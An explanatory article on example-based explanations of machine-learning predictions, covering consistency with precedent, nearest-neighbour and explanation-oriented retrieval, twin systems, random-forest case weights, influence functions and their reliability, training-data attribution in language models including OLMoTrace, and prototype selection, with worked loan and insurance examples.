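van Woerkom and colleagues repeated the check on these and other datasets. They compared directions set by correlation with directions set by logistic regression, a statistical model that considers all the features together. The last two columns of the table give the share of records that do not violate the rule.

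| Data | What the outcome records | Records | Correlation | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom customers | Whether the customer left | 7,010 | 59.2% | 95.6% |
| Master's applicants | Likely admission | 500 | 80.2% | 91.2% |
| Mushrooms | Edible or poisonous | 8,124 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Dutch tort law | Duty to repair damage, by formula | 1,024 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Invented welfare benefit | Eligibility, by formula | 99,988 | 71.1% | 48.5% |
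| COMPAS records | Reoffending within two years | 5,873 | 8.1% | 8.1% |

Some of these violations come from the way researchers set the features' directions. For the telecom customers, using logistic regression instead of correlation removed most of the conflicts. Neither method can solve a problem in the welfare data, which concern a benefit that helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be nearby if the spouse is an inpatient but far away if the spouse is an outpatient, so distance has no fixed direction. Correlation gave it a tiny positive value and logistic regression a tiny negative one, and this arbitrary difference changed consistency by more than 20 percentage points. When van Woerkom and colleagues removed the features without a fixed direction and relabelled the records, consistency rose to 100%.

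The COMPAS records are the only clearly real-world data in the table. They describe people in the American criminal justice system whom the COMPAS software had assessed for their risk of reoffending, but the outcome in this analysis is whether each person actually reoffended. Over 90% of the records violate the rule, and a few unusual people cause most of the conflicts. One is a 49-year-old woman who reoffended despite having no earlier offences. By the rule, the 2,296 people who were at least as risky as her on every feature but did not reoffend should have done so too. A 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences who did not reoffend conflicts with 1,765 people who were no riskier than him on any feature but did reoffend.

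van Woerkom and colleagues conclude that reoffending does not follow precedent, because nobody commits a crime in order to be consistent with what someone else did. They contrast it with an official's judgement of risk, which ought to be consistent. To test this, they reduced the data to age and earlier offences, and replaced what people did with the verdict of a short rule. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. All 907 of the resulting records were consistent.

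This doesn't show that real officials are consistent. The rule never gives someone a more lenient verdict for being younger or having more offences, so its verdicts could not have violated Horty's principle. None of the datasets contains decisions that judges, lenders or insurers actually made, and how often such decisions break the rule remains unknown. The COMPAS records do show that events such as Claire's accident make poor precedents.

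### What a nearest neighbour leaves out

More recent proposals for medicine often go back to relying on resemblance alone. In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) imagine a model that finds a patient similar to one earlier patient who died soon and another who survived for a moderate time, and predicts a risk in between. They expect this to appeal to clinicians, who often recall typical cases themselves. But the patient's doctor would not learn how the three patients are alike, and could not argue that a difference between them matters. Averaging the two outcomes also ignores why the earlier patients died when they did, whereas CASEY would have started from that explanation and adapted it to the new patient.

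None of the earlier programs did everything. PROTOS could justify a match but copied its diagnosis from the matched case, and HYPO produced arguments for both sides without deciding between them. The programs also depended on knowledge that people supplied by hand, such as CASEY's causal model and the list of dimensions in trade-secret law. The welfare data show that even the simplest part of that knowledge, which outcome each feature favors, can be unreliable when extracted from the records alone.

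The insurer could at least state the directions easily. It could tell Sarah that it chose Claire for her mileage and night driving, and estimate how much lower Claire's risk would have been with 50 fewer miles a month and fewer trips after dark. It could also let Sarah ask for a counterexample, such as a driver with habits like hers who pays the lowest premium. If the insurer had to explain why that driver's case was different, Sarah would learn far more about its reasons than she does from Claire's accident.

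## How is the most similar past case found?

CASEY used a causal model to decide which patients were alike, and HYPO used a list of dimensions. Programs without such knowledge usually measure distance instead. For example, k-nearest neighbours predicts the most common answer among the k closest records. A program that explains another model's decision can find the closest records in the same way and show them to the user. In both cases the result depends on the distance rule, and even a lender with a very simple policy has several rules to choose from.

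### A lender with three past cases

Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant's income minus debt, both in thousands, exceeds 20. An applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 26 scores 19, so the lender refuses her. The lender has three past cases on file.

| Past case | Income | Debt | Score | Decision | Distance from applicant | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 25 | 21 | Approved | 1.4 | 2 |
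| B | 40 | 30 | 10 | Refused | 6.4 | 9 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 15 | Refused | 24.2 | 4 |

A is the nearest by either measure, but the lender approved A. Poché and colleagues consider this a serious problem, because a similar case should make sense of the decision, and one with the opposite result is confusing. If the lender searches only among the refusals, B is nearest by ordinary distance and C is nearest by the model's score. Either choice is defensible, since B's finances look more like the applicant's, while C had much more income and debt but a score closer to hers.

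Dodge distinguishes three ways of searching around a case. A program can report every case within a fixed distance, the k nearest cases whatever their outcome, or the k nearest cases with a particular outcome. With a distance limit of 10, the first method would give this applicant one approval and one refusal. With k set to 1, the second would give her A, and the third, looking for refusals, would give her B. Each method would probably give her a different idea of how secure the refusal was.

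The vote of a nearest-neighbour classifier is just as sensitive. With k set to 1 it would approve the applicant, but with k set to 3 it would refuse her by two votes to one. If the votes were weighted by inverse distance, A would outweigh B and C together and she would get the loan. Bridge and Cummins (2005), in *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, warn that such votes can be very close. Two neighbours with similarities of 0.4 each beat one with a similarity of 0.75, by 0.8 to 0.75, and an explanation that shows only the winning side hides how close the vote was.

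### Why the nearest case may not persuade

Two more past cases, D and E, were also refused. D had an income of 46 and a debt of 26, which gives a score of exactly 20, just short of approval. E had an income of 44.5 and the same debt, for a score of 18.5. With these cases added, E is now the nearest, at a distance of 0.5, and D is next at 1.

The applicant could object to being compared with E, since she earns more than E did. D is a better case for explaining her refusal, because D earned more than she does, owed the same and still didn't get the loan. This is the a fortiori reasoning that Horty formalised for courts. The other refusals don't support hers in this way, because B and E were weaker applicants than she is and C had far more debt.

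In 2004, Dónal Doyle and colleagues built this idea into a method called explanation-oriented retrieval. Bridge and Cummins introduce it with the example of a conversation in a bar. To convince a friend that she is over the drink-driving limit, you would cite someone of her weight who had eaten as little and drunk less, but was still over the limit. The ideal case lies between the new case and the decision boundary. To find one, Doyle's method scores past cases by how useful they would be as explanations, instead of by similarity. Cases whose outcome differs from the prediction score zero. For the rest, an expert draws a curve for each feature. If the prediction is "over the limit", the curve for alcohol is high for people who drank somewhat less than the friend, declines gently for those who drank much less, and is low for those who drank more.

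In a test of the method, an expert preferred the case nearer the boundary over the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was a comparison in which the nearest neighbour was identical to the new case. The test was small. The method also takes work to set up, because each feature needs a separate curve for each possible outcome.

Bridge and Cummins wanted to find the same kind of case without using the curves. The simplest of their three methods finds the nearest case with the opposite outcome, then picks the case closest to that one among those with the applicant's outcome. For the loan applicant, the first step finds A and the second finds D. But when the boundary is irregular, the second step can find a case near A that is not very similar to the applicant. So the other two methods also check whether the chosen case lies between the applicant and A, either by overall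 similarity or feature by feature.

They compared the methods on records of 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs, which gave each person's weight, gender, last meal, units of alcohol and hours of drinking, along with a breathalyser result. Thirty staff and students from their department saw pairs of explanations and chose the more convincing one in each pair. The simplest new method beat Doyle's by 27 to 2, and the other two won by 21 to 6 and 22 to 6. But the plain nearest neighbour was not among the options, so the evidence for preferring boundary cases to it still comes mainly from the nine earlier comparisons.

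A search for persuasive cases can also pick out records with errors because, as Bridge and Cummins point out, these tend to lie at the edges of their class, where the search methods look. Suppose a clerk had once mistakenly refused someone with a score of 23. That person would be better placed than D, so the refusal would look like an even stronger argument against the applicant.

From D alone, she also can't tell how close she came to being approved. If the lender showed her A as well, she could see that the boundary runs between two people very much like her. For uncertain predictions, Bridge and Cummins similarly suggest showing cases for each of the competing outcomes. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, describe "even if" explanations, which they call semi-factuals. D could serve as one: even if her income had been 46, the lender would have refused her.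 She could learn from A what would have been enough for approval.

### Borrowing the distance from a neural network

Except for the search by score, these searches compare the records without using the model. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, describe one remedy for neural networks, a twin system in which two models work side by side on the same data. The network makes the prediction, and a nearest-neighbour program retrieves cases to explain it, using feature weights taken from the network. Keane and colleagues give the example of a farmer whose network predicts 23 tons of grass next week. The nearest-neighbour program finds a week two years earlier with similar weather and fertiliser use, when the farm produced 22.5 tons.

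One way to get the weights is to set a feature to zero throughout the training data and measure how much the predictions change. These weights are global, meaning they are the same for every case. Conor Nugent and Pádraig Cunningham compute local weights instead. Their method creates many slightly altered versions of the new case, has the network classify them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the weights for that one search.

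Kenny and Keane's method, COLE, compares cases by how much each feature contributed to their results. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight, so two cases are close if each feature contributed a similar amount to both results. For more complex networks, COLE estimates these contributions with existing techniques.

Comparing contributions doesn't change any of the distances under the lender's rule, because the weights are +1 for income and −1 for debt. The applicant's contributions are 45 and −26 and A's are 46 and −25, so the distance between them is still 1.4. A twin that compared contributions would therefore still rank B as a better match than C. Only comparing scores puts C ahead of B, because it ignores how income and debt produced the applicant's 19. Whoever builds a twin has to decide whether two cases are alike when the model gives them similar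 results, or only when it does so for similar reasons.

Keane and colleagues say that contributions lead to neighbours with the same predicted class as the new case. This may often be true, but A is a counterexample, and people are most likely to dispute cases near the boundary.

Kenny and Keane compared seven weighting methods by checking how often the twin's predictions matched the network's, and COLE did best. Keane and colleagues take such agreement as credible evidence that the twin has captured how the network decides. It is some evidence, but two models can give all the same answers while using different features, so faithfulness has to be tested separately. Kenny and Keane more cautiously say that a twin comes closer to justifying a prediction than to revealing how the network made it.

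### Neighbours in latent space

For images, programs often search the network's latent space directly. Poché and colleagues trace this back to Caruana, who proposed measuring the straight-line distance between two cases in the last hidden layer, the final set of internal numbers before the output. Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel's Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (2018) also searches the network's internal representations, but compares them by cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of two vectors and not their length.

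Such a search can help diagnose a mistake. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019), a survey of earlier twins, includes an example of a network that misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The nearest training images in latent space are labelled 0 but look like sixes, so a developer who saw them would know which part of the training data to check.

However, plain latent distance counts every internal number equally, even those that hardly affect the prediction. For example, a network's last layer might have two units, with weights of 0 and 2 for the predicted class. A new photograph produces the values (8, 3), one stored photograph produces (8, 1), and another produces (2, 3). A search by latent distance would choose the first stored photograph, which is at a distance of 2 rather than 6, because it matches the new one on a unit that has no effect on this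 class. Multiplying the values by the weights gives contributions of (0, 6) for the new photograph, (0, 2) for the first stored one and (0, 6) for the second. COLE would therefore choose the second, whose contributions are identical to those of the new photograph.

Contributions may not always be the better choice. Poché and colleagues note that researchers have questioned whether the techniques for estimating these contributions capture what a deep network does, and they find no approach that clearly prevails. All of these searches can also be slow because the simplest version compares the new case with every training record, though faster methods exist. If the data are sparse around the new case, even the nearest neighbour may be too far away to be relevant.

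### Cases inside a random forest

One common kind of model already makes its predictions from weighted cases. A decision tree sorts records with a series of questions, such as whether income exceeds 50, until each record reaches an end point called a leaf. When the tree predicts a number, it normally gives the average outcome of the training records in that leaf. A random forest grows many trees, each built with some randomness, and averages their predictions.

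An average of averages is itself a weighted average. For a forest of T trees, the prediction for a new case x is

ŷ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) yᵢ, where wᵢ(x) = (1/T) Σₜ sᵢₜ(x) / nₜ(x)

Here yᵢ is the outcome of training record i, and nₜ(x) is the number of training records in the leaf that x reaches in tree t. The term sᵢₜ(x) is 1 if record i is in that leaf and 0 if it isn't. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. (Trees usually train on random samples of the records, drawn with replacement. A record that a tree drew twice then counts twice in that tree, and one that it didn't draw counts for nothing.)

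Suppose a forest of three trees predicts how much a lender will lose on a loan. In the first tree, the applicant shares a leaf with past borrowers F and G. In the second, she shares a leaf with F, G, H and J, and in the third with K alone.

| Borrower | Loss (thousands) | Leaves shared with applicant | Weight | Weight × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| G | 4 | 2 of 3 | 0.250 | 1.00 |
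| H | 0 | 1 of 3 | 0.083 | 0 |
| J | 6 | 1 of 3 | 0.083 | 0.50 |
| K | 9 | 1 of 3 | 0.333 | 3.00 |

The trees predict losses of 3, 3 and 9, which average 5, and the last column also adds up to 5. Some programs measure similarity by the number of shared leaves, which would put F and G ahead of K. But K has the largest weight because it had a leaf to itself. An explanation that showed F as the most similar case would leave out K, which accounts for most of the predicted loss.

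Weighted cases of this kind are faithful by construction, because the model's output is their sum. A nearest-neighbour method that predicts by averaging has the same form, with a weight of 1/k for each of the k closest cases and zero for the rest. Dodge would allow similar cases as explanations only for nearest-neighbour models or something close to them, and cites figures from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, to show how rare such models are. In 2021 they accounted for at most 3.3% of submissions, but decision trees and random forests appeared in 74.1%. Dodge's exception may therefore cover far more models than the 3.3% figure suggests.

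The weights account for the final averaging but not for how the training data shaped the questions in the trees. If K had never been a customer, the forest might have had different trees, so the lender can't tell from K's weight how much the prediction would have changed.

A realistic forest also involves too many cases to show. With 500 trees and five records in each leaf, up to 2,500 past borrowers can have some weight in a prediction. If they were all different people, each would carry 0.04% of the weight, and the top three together would carry 0.12%. In practice the same people tend to appear in many leaves, so the weights are usually more concentrated. The lender could show the few cases with the most weight and state their share of the total.

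The formula works for yes-or-no outcomes if the forest averages the share of each outcome in the leaves, but not if each tree casts a single vote for the majority outcome. It also doesn't work for boosted models, because each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so its leaves hold corrections rather than average outcomes. A program can still count shared leaves in a boosted model, but the count only measures similarity.

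### Choosing neighbours that look typical

Explanation-oriented retrieval looks for cases near the decision boundary. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, instead choose typical members of the predicted class. They designed the method for people who can't judge the images themselves and tested it on handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script.

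For each digit, the method first finds the patches that matter to the network. It applies LIME, a technique that alters parts of an image and watches the effect on the prediction, to 1,000 training images, and keeps the patches that recur. It then neutralises each patch across many images and discards those that barely affect the network's confidence. After removing near-duplicates, it builds a prototype for the digit by taking the median value of every pixel over all the training images. Finally, it gives each training image N in the predicted class c a score:

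L(N) = ρ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

P is the prototype, and each Mᵢ is a mask that equals 1 inside an important patch and 0 elsewhere. The formula adds up the squared differences from the prototype inside those patches, and ρ is a constant that Ford and Keane set to 1. The user sees the three images with the lowest scores.

If the network has mistaken one digit for another, three typical examples of the wrong digit should look obviously unlike the image. The ordinary nearest neighbours may hide the mistake, since they are likely to be unusual examples that happen to resemble the image. Ford and Keane report that people recognised errors better with their method.

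They also compared it with an ordinary twin on 50 correct and 50 incorrect predictions. The chosen images were further from the new image (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92) and closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55). The second result is expected, because the method selects images for closeness to the prototype.

More oddly, the formula uses only the new image's predicted class, not the image itself. If the method ranks every training image in that class, everyone whose digit the network classifies as a 4 will see the same three examples of a 4. Ford and Keane also describe a preliminary step in which the twin retrieves candidates for the particular image, which could make the selection vary. Even so, the method's output is closer to a set of prototypes than to a similar case.

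### Mixed records and long ones

A real loan application also contains features such as occupation and marital status, which have no obvious place on a scale. Bridge and Cummins handle such data by computing a similarity between 0 and 1 for each feature and taking a weighted average. For a number, they divide the difference between the two values by the feature's range and subtract the result from 1. For a category, the similarity is 1 if the values match and 0 if they don't.

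Both rules can mislead. If incomes on file run from 0 to 100, a difference of 10 lowers the income similarity by 0.1. Adding one customer with an income of 1,000 would reduce that to 0.01, so income would barely affect comparisons between the other customers. For categories, the matching rule treats a drinker who had no meal as equally unlike one who had a snack and one who had a full dinner. Bridge and Cummins suggest putting the meals in order (none, snack, lunch, full), so that none and snack have a similarity of two-thirds, and none and lunch one-third. They leave open how to handle missing values. A program can calculate a distance without knowing someone's weight, but it is unclear whether people would find the resulting comparison convincing.

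Irrelevant columns cause a different problem, because they make near and far cases harder to tell apart. By ordinary distance, B is about four and a half times as far from the loan applicant as A is. Suppose the lender adds 100 columns that have nothing to do with repayment, and the applicant differs from both A and B by 1 on each. The distances become √102 and √141, or 10.1 and 11.9, so B is now only 18% further away than A. In real data the irrelevant differences would vary from person to person and could easily reverse the order. Feature weights taken from a model can help by reducing the influence of columns that the model ignores.

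Dodge argues that explanations by similar cases suffer especially when the data leave out columns that matter, because two people with similar records can still differ greatly in ways the records don't show. Sarah and Claire might no longer look alike if the insurer knew how much each of them drank or how willing they were to take risks.

A person also has to read the case the program finds. Bridge and Cummins saw an expert struggle with cases of only 14 features, far fewer than the 500 columns Karolczak and Stefanowski worry about. Hiding the less important features would make the comparison easier, but Bridge and Cummins fear users would suspect that someone was trying to fool them.

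## Which training examples produced the prediction?

A search by distance can find the past borrower most like a new applicant, but it can't show whether that borrower's record affected the model. To find out, the lender could delete the record, retrain the model on the rest and compare the two predictions for the applicant. The difference between them is the deleted record's leave-one-out influence.

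### Removing one record

Suppose a lender predicts the loss on every new loan by averaging the losses on four past loans, which were 2, 4, 6 and 12 thousand. The prediction is 6. (The last column of the table gives an estimate that the next part explains.)

| Past loss | Average without it | Change in prediction | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.33 | +1.33 | +1.00 |
| 4 | 6.67 | +0.67 | +0.50 |
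| 6 | 6.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 4.00 | −2.00 | −1.50 |

The loan that lost exactly 6, the predicted amount, has no influence on the prediction, while the loan whose loss is furthest from 6 has the most.

Leave-one-out influence can also miss records that mattered. If a lender copies the decision of the single nearest past case, and two identical refusals tie for nearest, deleting either one leaves the other in place. So each has an influence of zero, although deleting both might get the applicant her loan. *Integrated Influence* (2025) describes the general problem, which is that deleting a record removes only the information that no other record contains. A search by distance tends to find near-duplicate records such as the two refusals.

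### Estimating the effect without retraining

A lender with a million records would have to train a million models to measure each record's influence by deleting it and retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics. Training adjusts a model's numbers, called parameters, to make its average error, or loss, as low as possible. An influence function calculates how the parameters would respond to a tiny change in one record's weight in that average, then scales up the result to estimate the effect of removing the record.

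The calculation starts with the gradient of the loss on the training record. The gradient has one number per parameter, which is the rate at which the error on that record grows as the parameter increases. When training has finished, the gradients of all the records sum to zero, so the parameters stop changing. Removing one record makes the sum nonzero, so the parameters move in a direction that increases the error on that record.

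How far they drift depends on the other records. The Hessian, a table of second derivatives, describes how sharply the average loss curves around the current parameters. Where it curves sharply, a small move restores the balance, and where it is nearly flat the parameters travel further. Multiplying the record's gradient by the inverse of the Hessian gives the size and direction of the move. The gradient of the loss on the test case then converts that move into a change in the error on the case the lender wants to explain:

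change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the deleted record, n is the number of training records and H is the Hessian. A positive result means that deleting the record would increase the error.

The lender's model has one parameter, the average. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each loan is the prediction minus the outcome, and the Hessian is 1. For the loan that lost 12, the gradient is −6, so removing it should change the prediction by −6/4, or −1.5. The true change is −2. The estimates in the table are all a quarter too small, but with 1,000 loans the shortfall would be only 0.1%. If the new borrower's loan goes on to lose 3, its gradient is 3 and the estimated change in error is 3 × −1.5, or −4.5. The error actually falls by 4, from 4.5 to 0.5, so the loan that lost 12 was making this prediction worse.

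For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian would have a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang avoid building it. They approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient once, then multiply the result by the gradient of each training record.

Their examples show that a training image's influence on a prediction can differ greatly from its resemblance to the test image. They trained two models to tell dogs from fish. The first was a support vector machine that compared pixels, and training images whose pixels differed greatly from the test image's had almost no influence. The second was a neural network, and some of the images that most helped it recognise a fish were photographs of dogs. Many training images of a handwritten 7 also made a model that told 1s from 7s less likely to recognise another 7.

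Influential records can also reveal a fault in the data. Koh and Liang took the records of 20,000 diabetic patients, including 24 children under 10, and removed 20 children who had not returned to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the resulting model wrongly classified many other children. Koh and Liang picked one of these errors at random, calculated the influence of every training record, and found that the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as anyone else. The problem was not obvious from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child.

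### Adding up contributions instead

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) splits a network's output into a sum over the training records, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), instead of asking what would happen without a record. The term k compares the new case with record i as they enter the network's last layer, and αᵢ is the record's weight. The sum resembles the weighted cases in a random forest, except that a contribution can be negative. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that the sum is valid only if training penalised large weights in the last layer and reached a point where the loss was no longer changing. The sum also covers only the last layer, so it can't show how a record shaped earlier layers.

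*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which tracks how the error on a prediction changes during training. Suppose the lender's model learns its average in small steps, has reached 6, and moves to 7 after a step that uses the loan of 12. For a borrower who loses 3, that step raises the error from 4.5 to 8. TracIn attributes each such change to the record used in the step and adds up the changes over the whole of training. Replaying every step would be slow, so in practice it uses a few saved copies of the model. For each copy, it multiplies the two gradients by each other and by the step size. In this example, that gives an estimated rise of 3, while the actual rise is 3.5. TracIn would give two identical records equal credit for their steps, even if deleting either one would have made no difference.

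### How accurate are influence functions?

The mathematics assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Both assumptions hold for some simple models, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and there Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining. Neural networks usually break both assumptions, but for a network with about 2,600 parameters, Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between the estimates and the results of retraining for the 100 most influential records.

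Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) showed in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that this success did not carry over to larger networks. They took the 40 records with the highest estimated influence and checked whether retraining put them in the same order. For handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.87 in a small network like Koh and Liang's but only 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On a tiny dataset of flowers, it fell from 0.97 to 0.51 when they trained without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The accuracy of the estimates also varied between test images in the same model, so a user could not safely trust one explanation after checking a few others.

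On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15, but here the retraining was unreliable too. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for longer without removing any photographs, the loss on one test image dropped by 0.679. A change that large can easily hide the effect of a single photograph.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued that influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of something other than the effect of retraining without a record. In practice, programs add a term that keeps the parameters close to their current values, and they start from a model that may not have finished training. The result estimates what would happen if someone trained that model to do worse on one record while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current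 values. Bae and colleagues call this the proximal Bregman response function. They deleted 20 random training images, one at a time, and compared the estimates with three versions of the true effect. The table gives the correlations for handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
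| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The figures for retraining may make the estimates look worse than they are, since random records mostly have little influence and Basu and colleagues had found that the estimates were less accurate for such records. Bae and colleagues also rightly note that retraining mixes the effect of deleting a record with the effect of training for longer. They found the proximal response good enough for tasks such as spotting mislabelled data, but it is less suitable for explaining a decision to the person affected. An applicant who reads that a past loan influenced her refusal will probably think the lender might have approved her without that loan in the training data, and the last column provides no evidence for that.

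Even exact retraining doesn't give a single answer, because a network's random starting values and the order of its data affect the result. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore ask how a record changes the whole range of models that training could produce. Measuring this takes a lot of computation. To check the effect of deleting just 50 passages from a small language model's training text, *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs, with 51 models for each of 50 random seeds.

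### Why the top results can look odd

A record that the model fits badly has a large gradient, so it tends to have a large influence on many predictions. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) looked up the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test photographs. Influence functions returned only 4,869 different images, many of them outliers or mislabelled. These would be useful to a developer looking for errors, but less useful to a customer. An insurer that explained its decisions this way might show thousands of people the same unusual driver's record, exposing it each time.

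RelatIF divides a record's influence on the test case by the size of its effect on the model as a whole:

relative influence = I(z_test, z) / ‖H⁻¹ ∇L(z)‖

An outlier that changes every prediction scores lower than an ordinary training example that mainly affects the prediction being explained. For the same 10,000 photographs, this scoring returned 26,430 different images. The network gave the correct labels of these images an average probability of 0.928, compared with 0.511 for the images returned before.

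Barshan and colleagues consider these examples more intuitive, but they did not test them on users. The division also discards information about how much a record matters. In the lender's average, the loans of 2, 4 and 12 would all tie. When Barshan and colleagues deleted top-ranked images from a digit classifier's training data and retrained it, deleting those ranked by RelatIF changed the model about a tenth as much as deleting those ranked by ordinary influence functions. An insurer could fairly describe a record that RelatIF ranks highly as unusually specific to Sarah's case, but not as the one that affected her result most.

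People shown a training example as an explanation may not read it as a claim about influence. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) points out that someone who sees an influential training image may take it for another instance of the same behaviour, rather than an image whose absence would have changed the result. That reading makes no sense when an image of a dog helped a network recognise a fish.

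### Attribution in language models

A language model's training data can run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), but researchers have applied influence methods to large models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied them to models of up to 52 billion parameters, and estimated the proximal response rather than the effect of retraining. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced TrackStar, which scored all 365 million passages in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model.

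Retraining models of this size to check the scores is impractical, so researchers often test whether a method ranks passages that state a fact above other text when the model produces that fact. TrackStar did worse on this test than BM25, an ordinary search formula that matches shared words and gives rare words more weight. But the test assumes that a model learns a fact from the passages that state it, which may be wrong.

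Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence function estimates performed poorly on most of their tasks. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether training had finished. They also identified a deeper problem, which is that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

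Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test with small models in *Under the Influence*. They collected all the sentences they could find that supported a fact or contained a grammatical construction, then trained one model with those sentences and another without them. For the cases that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence methods ranked those sentences highly. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, while BM25 scored 100%. For facts, the best figure was 35% with one body of text and 26% with Wikipedia.

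The low scores for facts are only partly failures. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things that a fact connected, such as Paris without France, and a model may well learn partly from such sentences. Removing the supporting text lowered accuracy on the facts by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, so the models could evidently reach many of the answers in other ways. Some of the top results were harder to defend, including fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attributed these to a correction that favours very short texts.

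Different methods can give different answers for the same output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. For example, a company accused of relying on an author's books would have an obvious reason to do this.

### Matching the words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) looks for training text that exactly matches parts of a model's response, rather than estimating influence. It searches the 4.6 trillion training tokens of the open language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It finds the longest matching stretches of text and keeps those made up of the rarest words, about 23 stretches for a typical response of 458 tokens. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more, and uses BM25 to rank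 them by relevance to the conversation. The search takes about 4.5 seconds because Ai2 built a sorted index of the whole training text in advance.

One expert rated the documents' relevance to 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3. The first document shown averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. Liu and colleagues then tuned the system using ratings from another language model, which gave the final version 1.82 and 1.50, respectively, for the same two measures. These ratings measure whether a document is on the same topic as the response. Nobody removed the documents and retrained the model, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. Hanna Hajishirzi of Ai2 told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

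The intuition is reasonable for a long and unusual phrase that appears in only one document. It is much weaker for one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. This fact appears on many web pages, and the model would probably give the same answer if any one of them were removed from its training data. It might also have learned the fact from pages that don't match because they word it differently.

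A search for exact words can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely include a renamed variable. In longer snippets, each new name interrupted the match, leaving short fragments that many files share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

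Developers can still use a match to decide where to look. According to HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, one of Ai2's models wrongly gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, and Ai2 traced that answer to data from the last stage of training. Developers can test a lead like that by correcting the data, retraining the model and asking it the same question.

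## How are prototypes and criticisms chosen to summarise a class?

Influence methods explain one prediction at a time, so an insurer that wants to describe its safe drivers as a group needs prototypes instead. Suppose four drivers had no accident last year and made 0, 1, 2 and 6 night trips a week. The fourth is a nurse who works night shifts. If the insurer has room for only one or two of these records, it needs a rule for picking them.

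### Covering a class with few records

The four drivers average 2.25 night trips, but no driver has that record. The clustering method k-medoids picks k real records as centres to minimise the total distance from every record to its nearest centre. Poché and colleagues point out that these centres can serve as prototypes. With one centre, the drivers with 1 and 2 trips tie, because each is a total of 7 trips away from the others. With two centres, the best choice is the drivers with 1 and 6 trips. But k-medoids uses only the safe drivers' records, so it may choose someone who would fit just as well among the drivers who had accidents.

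Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, took the other classes into account. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each candidate. The balls around a class's prototypes should cover as many of its members as possible and as few outsiders as possible, and there should be few prototypes. This is a version of the set-cover problem in computer science, which asks for the smallest collection of sets that together contain every item. Finding the exact answer can take far too long for large datasets, so Bien and Tibshirani prefer a greedy search, which adds one prototype at a time and never takes one back. Each step adds the record with the largest gain:

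gain = class members newly covered − outsiders inside the ball − λ

The penalty λ for each prototype is usually 1/n, where n is the number of records, so it only breaks ties. The search stops when no remaining record has a positive gain.

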